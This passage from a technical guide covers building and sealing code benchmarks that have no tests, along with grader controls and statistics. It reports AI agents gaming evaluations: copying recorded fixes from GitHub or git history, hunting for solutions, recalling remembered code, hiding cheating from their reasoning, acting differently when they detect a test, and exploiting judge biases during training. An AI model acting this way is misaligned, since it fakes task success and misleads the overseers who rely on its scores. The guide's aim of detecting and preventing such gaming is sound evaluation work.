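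Cursor has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public benchmarks, because it sells Composer in competition with the other models in the table and prefers its own benchmark of private code. But Cursor is unlikely to have slanted these results, because Composer had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro and fell from ninth place to last among the 18 configurations listed for the multilingual tasks.

The size of the gaps is less certain than their existence. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the instructions, and that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used copies of the repositories from before the SWE-bench team corrected theirs by removing later history.

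### Other measurements

Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. A leading model had copied the recorded change word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to the 14 percentage points Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's study.

Some of the 114 may have failed by chance, because agents don't solve the same tasks each time. But in another team's repair, which Dan and colleagues cite, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. If chance explained most of the changes, the two numbers would be closer.

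Results for the same model can differ widely between set-ups. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removing later history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro by nearly seven points with the internet already off, whereas Cursor blocked both the history and the internet and found a drop of less than one point. The two teams used different agent software and instructions, which is the most likely explanation. A benchmark builder therefore can't correct one study's scores by subtracting the drop measured in another.

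Scores for ten of the 13 commercial models in that comparison changed by about a point or less, so the leak distorted the ranking instead of raising every score equally. The open model Qwen3-Coder Next scored 57.75% with later history in place, level with Opus 4.6, but 43.39% without it, seven points behind. Instructions also affected scores. Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.81% when the researchers told it to consult the history, compared with 49.68% in the sealed version.

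Lookups seem to have become much more common since 2025. Late that year, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its records of five models on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that only OpenAI's o3 had solved any by reading newer code, which it did twice. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a game-programming benchmark, four agent configurations retrieved the original project's source code when the network was open. But when Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs.

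### How to seal a run

A builder can close the known routes in five steps:

1. Copy the project's files at the base commit into a new folder, and start a fresh history there with a single commit.
2. Install whatever the agent needs, then close the network to everything except the model.
3. Keep the recorded change, the rubric and the grading program on another machine.
4. When the agent finishes, carry over only its patch.
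5. Read the transcripts afterwards, and count any run that broke the rules as a failure.

For Larder, the agent would receive the files from commit `7c1e0a4` and a history with one entry. The standard set-up in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* works this way, unlike the variant in which the agent found the bluemonday fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* uses a less strict option, which keeps the history up to the base commit and deletes the rest. That leaves the agent more to work with, but it is much harder to check than a single fresh commit, because the builder has to make sure that no later material remains anywhere in the project's storage.

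The builder should also remove any installed or stored copy of the project that is newer than the base commit, because it can reveal that a fix exists. In one of Cursor's runs, the task was to fix an old bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already installed on the machine, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that the developers had already fixed it and went looking for their solution.

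Closing the network is easiest if the builder separates preparation from the run. Dan and colleagues leave it open during installation, limit it to connections with the model while the agent works, and open it again for grading because some tests need downloads. They also switch off web tools that run elsewhere. Cursor's looser version still allowed package sites. CAISI had seen o3 install the latest release of a library and read the fix in it, so leaving package sites open can undo much of the benefit of blocking GitHub.

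Keeping the grading material off the agent's machine is simpler without tests, since that machine never has to run any part of the grader. The builder also has to consider what the agent can find on the web. One agent in Cursor's study found a copy of a SWE-bench page that displayed the hidden tests and the recorded change. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites a test by Scale AI in which blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. That test used web search questions, not coding tasks, but a published answer file would be just as useful to a coding agent.

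Carrying over only the patch is easy too, because a test-free grader needs nothing else from the agent's machine.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can reveal a route to the answer that the builder missed. CAISI learned from transcripts that a configuration file in one of its security tests contained the solution. It advises having several models review each transcript, and giving them the recorded change and examples of what does and doesn't break the rules. People can then check the cases where the models disagree.

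Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for keeping the answer out of reach. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong in less than half of cases, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the model it uses to monitor for cheating may miss some attempts.

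Reviewers also need to separate attempts to find the answer from successes, because models look for answers even where none can be found. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports this behavior in nearly every model tested.

A clear instruction reduces these attempts and is easy to add. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual with later history already removed. In some runs they told the agent to write its own solution and not to consult outside sources or recall the original code.

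| Model | Network open | Network closed | Network open, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Telling agents not to look up answers lowered scores almost as much as closing the network did. The share of runs in which agents tried to look up answers barely changed when the network was closed, at 59% to 91%, but fell to between 9% and 14% with the instruction. Many of these agents had apparently looked up answers because nobody had told them not to.

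Even with the instruction, about one run in ten still includes an attempt to reach the answer, and a different model might ignore the instruction. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that instructions can complement isolation but can't replace it. A builder should use both, since an explicit rule also makes it fair to fail a run that breaks it.

### One-shot questions

A benchmark can avoid most of this work by giving the model no tools. The model receives a single block of text, such as a bug report with the relevant files, and returns a patch or picks an option. It can't search the repository's history, inspect other files or alter the grading program. The builder only has to check that the company serving the model hasn't switched on web search.

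With a one-shot prompt, the builder can't test most of what agents do. The model can't follow a function into another file or try out its patch, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would work in a large repository. Somebody also has to choose which files to include, and a script that takes only the files the developers changed gives away part of the answer. For Larder, a prompt containing only `report.py`, `item.py` and `export.py` would reveal that the export needs attention. Adding several unrelated files makes this less obvious.

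One-shot questions are a low-effort way to compare how well models read and write code. If the benchmark is meant to measure agents, a sealed environment is worth the extra effort.

### What sealing does not stop

Recall from training is the largest remaining gap for public projects, and date limits are the main defence against it. Closing the network may even make recall more common, possibly because an agent that can't download a fix tries harder to recall it. Among runs without the special instruction, Ludwig and colleagues' panel of judging models classified 13% to 21% as successfully using remembered code when the network was open, and 23% to 34% when it was closed.

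Those percentages are rough, because it is hard to tell from a transcript whether code came from memory. For one of the models, human reviewers agreed with only 70% of the judges' verdicts on whether cheating had succeeded with the network closed. When models were told not to recall code, the percentages fell to between 4% and 9%. Some of that drop may be real, but a model can also use remembered code without mentioning it.

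A model can tailor its patch to a grader it has never seen. It could easily guess that a rubric for Larder's fix would include a criterion about undated items and perhaps one about adding a test. Such guesses are harmless when they lead to better work, but they become a problem when the grader rewards something that doesn't help the user, such as a comment claiming that the patch handles every case.

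Some models also recognise that they are taking a test, and sealing may make this easier. Developers rarely hand over a mature project with a single commit and no internet connection. A model that notices may work more carefully than it would for a customer, or follow rules it would otherwise ignore. The score can still show what the model can do, but it becomes weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Jain regards this as an open problem that environment design alone won't solve.

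Repeated tuning can inflate a score even if every run is honest. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good versions of an agent on a sealed benchmark, and each version's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score will be about 5.6 points above the versions' true level. If the company publishes only that score, the agent will look better than it is. Testing the chosen version on tasks the company has not used for tuning would remove the advantage.

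### When the score becomes a training reward

The argument for hiding the answer depends on the model learning nothing from its score. This is true in an ordinary benchmark run, because grading happens after the model has finished. In reinforcement learning, each score changes the model and so gives it information about the hidden answer.

This is easiest to see with edit similarity. A model that tries Larder's fix many times gets a higher reward whenever an attempt happens to come closer to the developers' wording. Training makes those attempts more likely, so the model can eventually reproduce a line it was never shown, even if the environment is sealed.

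A judging model reveals less about the recorded change, but training can still teach a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Suppose the judge scores patches with confident comments 0.03 higher on average. Random variation would hide that difference in a single benchmark run. Over thousands of attempts, the variation averages out and the advantage remains, so the model gradually writes more of those comments. This can happen without anyone intending it or giving the model information about the judge's preference.

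Tests have the same problem when they accept wrong patches. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection used for training, and found that the tests for a quarter of them accepted an incorrect patch. A weak test gives a few models an undeserved point in a benchmark, but during training it rewards the wrong patch and makes similar ones more likely on other tasks.

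Gui thinks that models picked up the habit of searching for answers in training environments that leaked them. This is plausible, since a model that finds the fix gets full reward for little work. But Gui tested the models only after they were trained, so the experiment can't confirm it. AISI's results are consistent with the idea. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than ability.

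A builder who uses the score as a reward should seal the training environments as strictly as the test environments. The final evaluation needs different tasks and preferably a judge from a different model family. If the reward keeps rising while the score from the evaluation judge stays flat, the model is probably learning the training judge's preferences. People should then read a sample of the highest-scoring patches before training continues.

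### The cost in realism

Developers routinely search the web and read old commits. The history may explain why a strange-looking line exists, and a library's documentation may describe a function that the fix needs. Without web access or the commit history, the benchmark tests a narrower skill.

Closing the network appears to deprive agents of only a modest amount of useful reference material. Ludwig and colleagues repeated their experiment on DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks are original rather than taken from a project's past fixes, so agents had much less to look up. Closing the network lowered scores there by 1.5 to 4.4 points, compared with 9 to 13 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. Most of the larger drop therefore probably came from losing access to the answers rather than to useful references. With so few tasks, even the smaller drop may be partly due to chance.

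Agents in CAISI's tests used the internet most often to install packages. A benchmark builder can install these in advance, which restores some of what the agent loses by working offline. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but allows package installation and access to some approved sites in its security tests.

If a benchmark skips builds to save effort and the project's dependencies aren't installed, the agent can't run its own patch and has to rely on reading the code. Models can still be compared because they all face the same limit, but the scores will understate what the agents could do with a working installation.

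Task descriptions sometimes contain links or images that an agent without web access cannot open. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this loss on the grounds that leaks are the greater risk. A builder can often avoid the loss by saving the linked pages as they stood before the fix and including them with the task.

The same paper counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used either of two common commands for reading the history. This is too strict, because it also penalises an agent for looking at old commits, as any careful developer might. Deleting the later history makes the penalty unnecessary.

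Some benchmarks are meant to measure how well agents use a project's history or the web, and sealing the environment would defeat their purpose. These benchmarks need tasks whose answers were never public, such as private or newly written ones. For a benchmark built from public history, sealed scores should be the main result. The builder can also run a small sample of tasks in an open environment and publish both scores to show how much each model depends on what it can look up.

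## Checking the benchmark before relying on it

A benchmark without tests or human labels can produce believable scores and still measure nothing useful. Its grader might reward long patches, or its tasks might be so easy that every model passes. The builder has no correct verdicts to compare with the grader's, but can check for results that any working benchmark should produce. For example, a much stronger model should beat a weaker one, and an empty patch should fail.

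### How Benchmark Factory accepts a benchmark

Shahidi and colleagues built this idea into Benchmark Factory, a system at Meta, and used it to make benchmarks for five groups of developers. Each task is a change that Meta's developers merged into a private repository. The model under test receives the change's title and summary and starts from the base commit. GPT-5.5 compares the model's patch with the recorded change and scores it from 0 to 100. The pass mark is between 60 and 80, depending on the benchmark.

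An agent builds each benchmark. It writes the query that selects the changes, runs four models on the resulting tasks (usually about 120), and checks two conditions:

- Each model must pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than every model in a lower tier.
- Every model's pass rate must be between 10% and 85%.

For four of the groups, Claude Opus 4.7 was the top tier, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were the middle tier, and Opus 4.5 was the bottom tier. Models in the same tier can finish in any order.

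If a candidate benchmark fails, the agent tries to repair it. It first changes the query, then changes how the tasks are presented, then fixes any technical faults. It may remove a task only if the task is defective, and it moves the pass mark last. It may not change the grader or the expected order unless outside evidence shows that they are wrong, because otherwise it could make almost any set of tasks pass.

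One group's benchmark needed one revision. In the first round, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, a gap too small for the 5-point rule. The agent rewrote the query to select larger changes, with three to six files and at least 50 lines. This replaced 81 of the 96 tasks used for the check. Opus 4.7 then passed 67%, the two middle models passed 59% each, and Opus 4.5 passed 35%, so the benchmark met both conditions.

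### Results on new tasks and other models

After accepting the five benchmarks, Shahidi and colleagues froze them, drew new tasks with the same queries, and made two comparisons they had not used to build the benchmarks.

| Comparison | Pass rates | Lead in points (95% interval) | Tasks | Groups with the expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 | 65.8% and 60.5% | 5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | 552 | 4 of 5 |
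| Opus 4.7 at high effort against low effort | 60.6% and 54.4% | 6.2 (2.2 to 10.2) | 551 | 5 of 5 |

The effort comparison is better evidence than the comparison between the GPT models. GPT-5.5 was the grader, so it may have favoured its own patches over GPT-5.4's, whereas both sides of the effort comparison came from the same Claude model. GPT-5.4 also produced no output in 10% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.5. On the 465 tasks where both GPT models produced a patch, GPT-5.5 led by 3.9 points.

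On two related benchmarks, a Claude judge ranked the agents in the same order as a GPT-5.5 judge but scored them about 11.5 points higher. A builder who changes the judge therefore has to reset the pass mark, even if the ranking stays the same.

Three engineers also reviewed 30 of the tasks, six from each group. They rated 15 tasks good, nine acceptable and six poor. Of the grader's 58 verdicts, they rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. The five wrong verdicts were the failures mentioned earlier, on tasks whose descriptions left out details such as the priority of an item. Only one engineer reviewed each task and could see the grader's reasoning, so a more independent review might have found more errors.

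The order check can't detect vague task descriptions, because they can lower every model's score equally. So reading a few dozen tasks and verdicts is worth the time, even for a builder who wants no human labels.

### Where people were still involved

Benchmark Factory doesn't need people to label each task, but people still sorted the models into tiers, reviewed every acceptance, and had to approve any second consecutive cut in the pass mark. They also intervened in the work for three of the five groups.

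Early on, someone entered an invalid model name for Opus 4.5, so it scored 0%. The agent building the benchmark took this as a sign of low ability and cut the pass mark from 80 to 60. Three models then scored within 1.2 points of each other, and the system accepted a benchmark that the team later had to retract. To prevent this, the agent now has to use the number of steps and tokens to check that the runs worked before it interprets a score.

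### A checklist of controls

A control is a submission or grader whose correct result the builder knows in advance. Even the simplest controls matter. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and beat an agent running GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and for those the grader counted doing nothing as correct.

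The table lists Benchmark Factory's controls as a checklist. The first five results come from 142 tasks, and the last two from a later run of 52.

| Control | What should happen | Result in Benchmark Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the recorded change | It passes | 100% passed |
| Submit an empty patch, or one that only adds a comment | It fails | 0% passed (comment only) |
| Submit another task's patch | It fails | 0% passed |
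| Submit padding as long as the recorded change | It fails | 0% passed |
| Submit only half of the changed files | It usually fails | 8% to 28% passed |
| Shuffle the recorded changes between tasks, then grade real patches | Scores fall to almost zero | Every model scored 0% |
| Score patches by length alone | The models do not come out in order | Rank correlation with the expected order was 0.18, against 0.91 for the real grader |

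The first two controls are easy enough to run on every task. Dan and colleagues ran both on the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and every recorded change passed the tests while every empty patch failed. For a rubric, the shuffling control means marking each patch against another task's criteria. If the recorded change scores badly on its own task's rubric, the builder should read that task or drop it.

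Shahidi and colleagues also built a deliberately bad benchmark from single-file changes of at most five lines. The four models' pass rates ranged from 91% to 95%, so the benchmark failed both conditions.

The order check can reject a sound benchmark when there are too few tasks. In the 52-task run, the real grader gave every model a higher average score than the models in lower tiers, but only three of the five pairs differed by 5 points in pass rate. The real grader would have failed the normal rule, so the researchers compared the graders under a looser rule they had set in advance.

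### Why the order of the models is not enough

Two of the faulty graders ranked the models in the correct order. One received the description and the patch but not the recorded change. The other received only the agent's account of its own work. The table gives the share of patches each grader passed.

| Grader | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 73% | 65% | 71% | 64% |
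| No recorded change | 100% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Agent's account only | 96% | 94% | 96% | 90% |

Most patches from these models probably look reasonable given the description. Without the recorded change, the judge has no working version to reveal a missing case or a wrong value, so it scores nearly every patch above the pass mark. Stronger models still write slightly more convincing patches, which keeps the average scores in the right order.

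Only the 85% limit ruled out these two graders. If the pass mark had been exactly 94, the grader that never saw any code would have met both conditions. A score that ranks models in the right order is related to ability, but a pass may still not mean that the patch does the job. We also don't know whether the real grader's pass rates are right, since these tasks have no tests and it wrongly failed some patches.

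### Is the check circular?

Benchmark Factory repairs a candidate benchmark until the known models rank in the expected order, so that ranking is weak evidence that the benchmark works. The repairs might have selected tasks that happen to suit Opus 4.7, or newer models in general.

For most benchmarks, the system sets aside a fifth of the tasks and never uses them to guide repairs, but this helps only a little. The recorded results cover 21 to 24 of these tasks for each of three groups, and only one group kept the full order with the required margin. The same query selected both these tasks and the ones used for repairs, so both sets would share any bias in it.

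The comparisons on unseen models are better evidence that the repairs did not fit only the quirks of four Claude models. If they had, there would have been no reason to expect GPT-5.5 to beat GPT-5.4. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. When the researchers shuffled the model names in simulations, a candidate met both conditions within five attempts no more than 1.4% of the time, although the simulations did not include repairs.

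But each comparison only confirmed an order that people already expected, so a benchmark tilted towards whatever newer models do well could have given the same results. Testing for that tilt requires an outside standard, such as test results for the tasks that have tests, or rankings of paired patches by experts who don't know which model wrote them. In one group, Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.6 according to three graders and a check that ran code. The team then put the two models in the same tier instead of looking for tasks that would separate them.

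Choosing individual tasks because strong models beat weak ones on them makes the circularity worse. In *Benchmark^2*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat a question as suspect if a smaller model answers it correctly and a larger one from the same family doesn't. They used this and other measures to cut 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge to about a third of their size. In a DeepSeek family whose results were used to choose the questions, the 32-billion-parameter model's lead over the 7-billion one grew from 15 to 35 points. In a Qwen family whose results weren't used, the corresponding lead grew from 17 to 28. Some of the extra separation therefore seems specific to the models used to choose the questions. Benchmark Factory avoids this by removing tasks only for defects.

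Leakage can also produce the expected order. Newer models may have memorised more of a public benchmark, and an agent run at high effort may gain more from lookups, as in Cursor's study. Meta's private code reduces the risk of contamination, but a builder who uses public code should apply date limits and seal the runs against lookups before checking the order.

### A six-point lead on 100 tasks

Suppose model A and model B attempt the same 100 tasks. Both pass 48 and both fail 18. A alone passes 20, and B alone passes 14, so A leads 68% to 62%.

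The 66 tasks with the same result for both models give no information about which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 34 would be like a coin toss. The exact paired test (the exact form of McNemar's test) gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(34,20) + C(34,21) + … + C(34,34)] / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.39

C(34,20) is the number of ways to choose 20 tasks out of 34. Equally good models would produce a gap this large about 39% of the time, so the result does not show that A is better. The models could still differ, since the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −5 to +17 points. With 34 disagreements, A would need to win 24 to 10, a lead of 14 points, to meet the usual 5% standard. A split of 23 to 11 falls just short (p = 0.058).

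The number of tasks needed depends on how often the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, gives a formula that can be rearranged as

tasks needed ≈ 7.85 × share of tasks with different results / lead²

for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead at the 5% level. With 34% disagreement, a 6-point lead needs 7.85 × 0.34 / 0.06² ≈ 740 tasks. If the models disagreed on only 10% of tasks, about 220 would do.

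### Repeated runs and repeated judgements

The paired test doesn't show how much each model's result would change on another attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36.

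The variation can be larger on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six agent-model pairings improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each pairing 52 times. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so a builder should read the best runs before trusting their scores.

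Repeating runs makes a score on the same tasks more precise, but it can't show that a lead would hold on other tasks. If fresh tasks are available, running 300 tasks once gives better evidence of a general lead than running 100 tasks three times. A few repeats are still needed to measure the variation between runs.

A single judge adds an error that more tasks can't remove. In simplified form, the formula in Anand (2026), *Ask Which, Not How Good*, is

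error variance = A / tasks + B / judges + C / (tasks × judges)

where A is the variation in a model's relative performance from task to task, B is the judges' disagreement about which models are better, and C is the remaining noise. With one judge, B stays the same however many tasks there are. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that judges scored from 0 to 5, no number of questions brought one judge up to the usual standard of reliability. Three other sets did better when Anand used only current judges. Side-by-side comparison almost removed B but favoured the answer shown first by 8.6 points. The size of B for code patches may differ, so a builder should have a second judge mark the same patches and measure it.

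### What to publish

Many code benchmarks leave out information that readers need. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility Matter*, reviewed 572 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025.

| What a builder should publish | Common omission in the survey |
|---|---|
| Dates of the changes, how the builder estimated them, and the models' training cutoffs | 82.5% did not address contamination |
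| Every filter, the number of changes left after it, and the search for duplicates | 62% or 65.7% did not remove duplicates or did not mention it (the paper gives both figures) |
| Results of the controls and of any human review | 48.1% had no quality check |
| The judge's exact version, its prompt, the rubrics and the pass mark | 38.8% did not publish prompts |
| The number of runs, the variation between them and the paired results | 64% did not repeat their evaluation |
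| Patches, verdicts and run logs | 80% did not provide logs |
| How the builder sealed the run: history, network access and web tools | No figure |

Some builders may have made checks they didn't report, and the earliest builders had little reason to consider contamination. Practice is improving in places. The number of new benchmarks with manual quality checks rose from 60 in 2024 to 159 in 2025, although the total number of benchmarks grew too.

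Keeping the patches is especially useful for a test-free benchmark, because a new judge can then score old submissions. Shahidi and colleagues had not stored theirs, so they had to rerun the models to test the faulty graders. Dan and colleagues set a good example by releasing the scripts, the exact settings and the grade for every task in every run. A builder who wants to keep current tasks private can publish their dates, filters and control results now, and the tasks after retiring the set.

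### When to retire a set

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its best models' scores are statistically alike and close to the maximum. They found high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 were private. They advise builders to set rules for retiring a benchmark when they design it.

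SWE-Bench Pro V2 has reached this point only for the strongest models. The table shows six of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested. The hard set contains 51 of the 642 tasks.

| Model | All tasks (95% interval) | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% (98.4 to 99.8) | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% (98.0 to 99.6) | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% (95.2 to 98.0) | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% (92.9 to 96.3) | 58.8% |
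| Inkling | 89.9% (87.3 to 92.0) | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% (84.4 to 89.6) | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 about six. The exact paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.5 however much those failures overlap, so the benchmark can't rank the two. It clearly separates both from Haiku 5.5, which failed 82. The fixes are older than the models, so some of these high scores may come from memorization.

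Scores spread more widely on the hard set, partly because of how its tasks were selected. A task qualified only if at least two of five model families had failed it, which guarantees lower scores for some of the models used in the selection. Even on the hard set, the top four systems score too close together to rank.

Scores on a test-free benchmark can reach a ceiling well below 100%. If about 9% of verdicts are wrongful failures, as in Meta's expert review, even a perfect model might score only about 90%. The builder should estimate this ceiling from reviewed failures rather than wait for scores near 100%.

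A reasonable rule is to stop ranking the leading models on a set when paired statistical tests can no longer distinguish them and their scores are near that ceiling. A set also shouldn't be used to support claims about unseen tasks once a new model's training data extends past the date of the set's newest change, even if scores are still low. Replacing the tasks takes relatively little work when nobody has to build test environments.

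A saturated benchmark can still be useful. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined runs on a benchmark of 45 tasks in reproducing scientific results, which agents had nearly mastered. It found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Weaker agents had never got far enough to expose many of these problems. After the repairs, the best agents still scored close to 100%, but they differed in cost and consistency. Developers can also use a saturated benchmark to test new versions of an agent. If every recent system passes a task and the new version fails it, something has probably broken.
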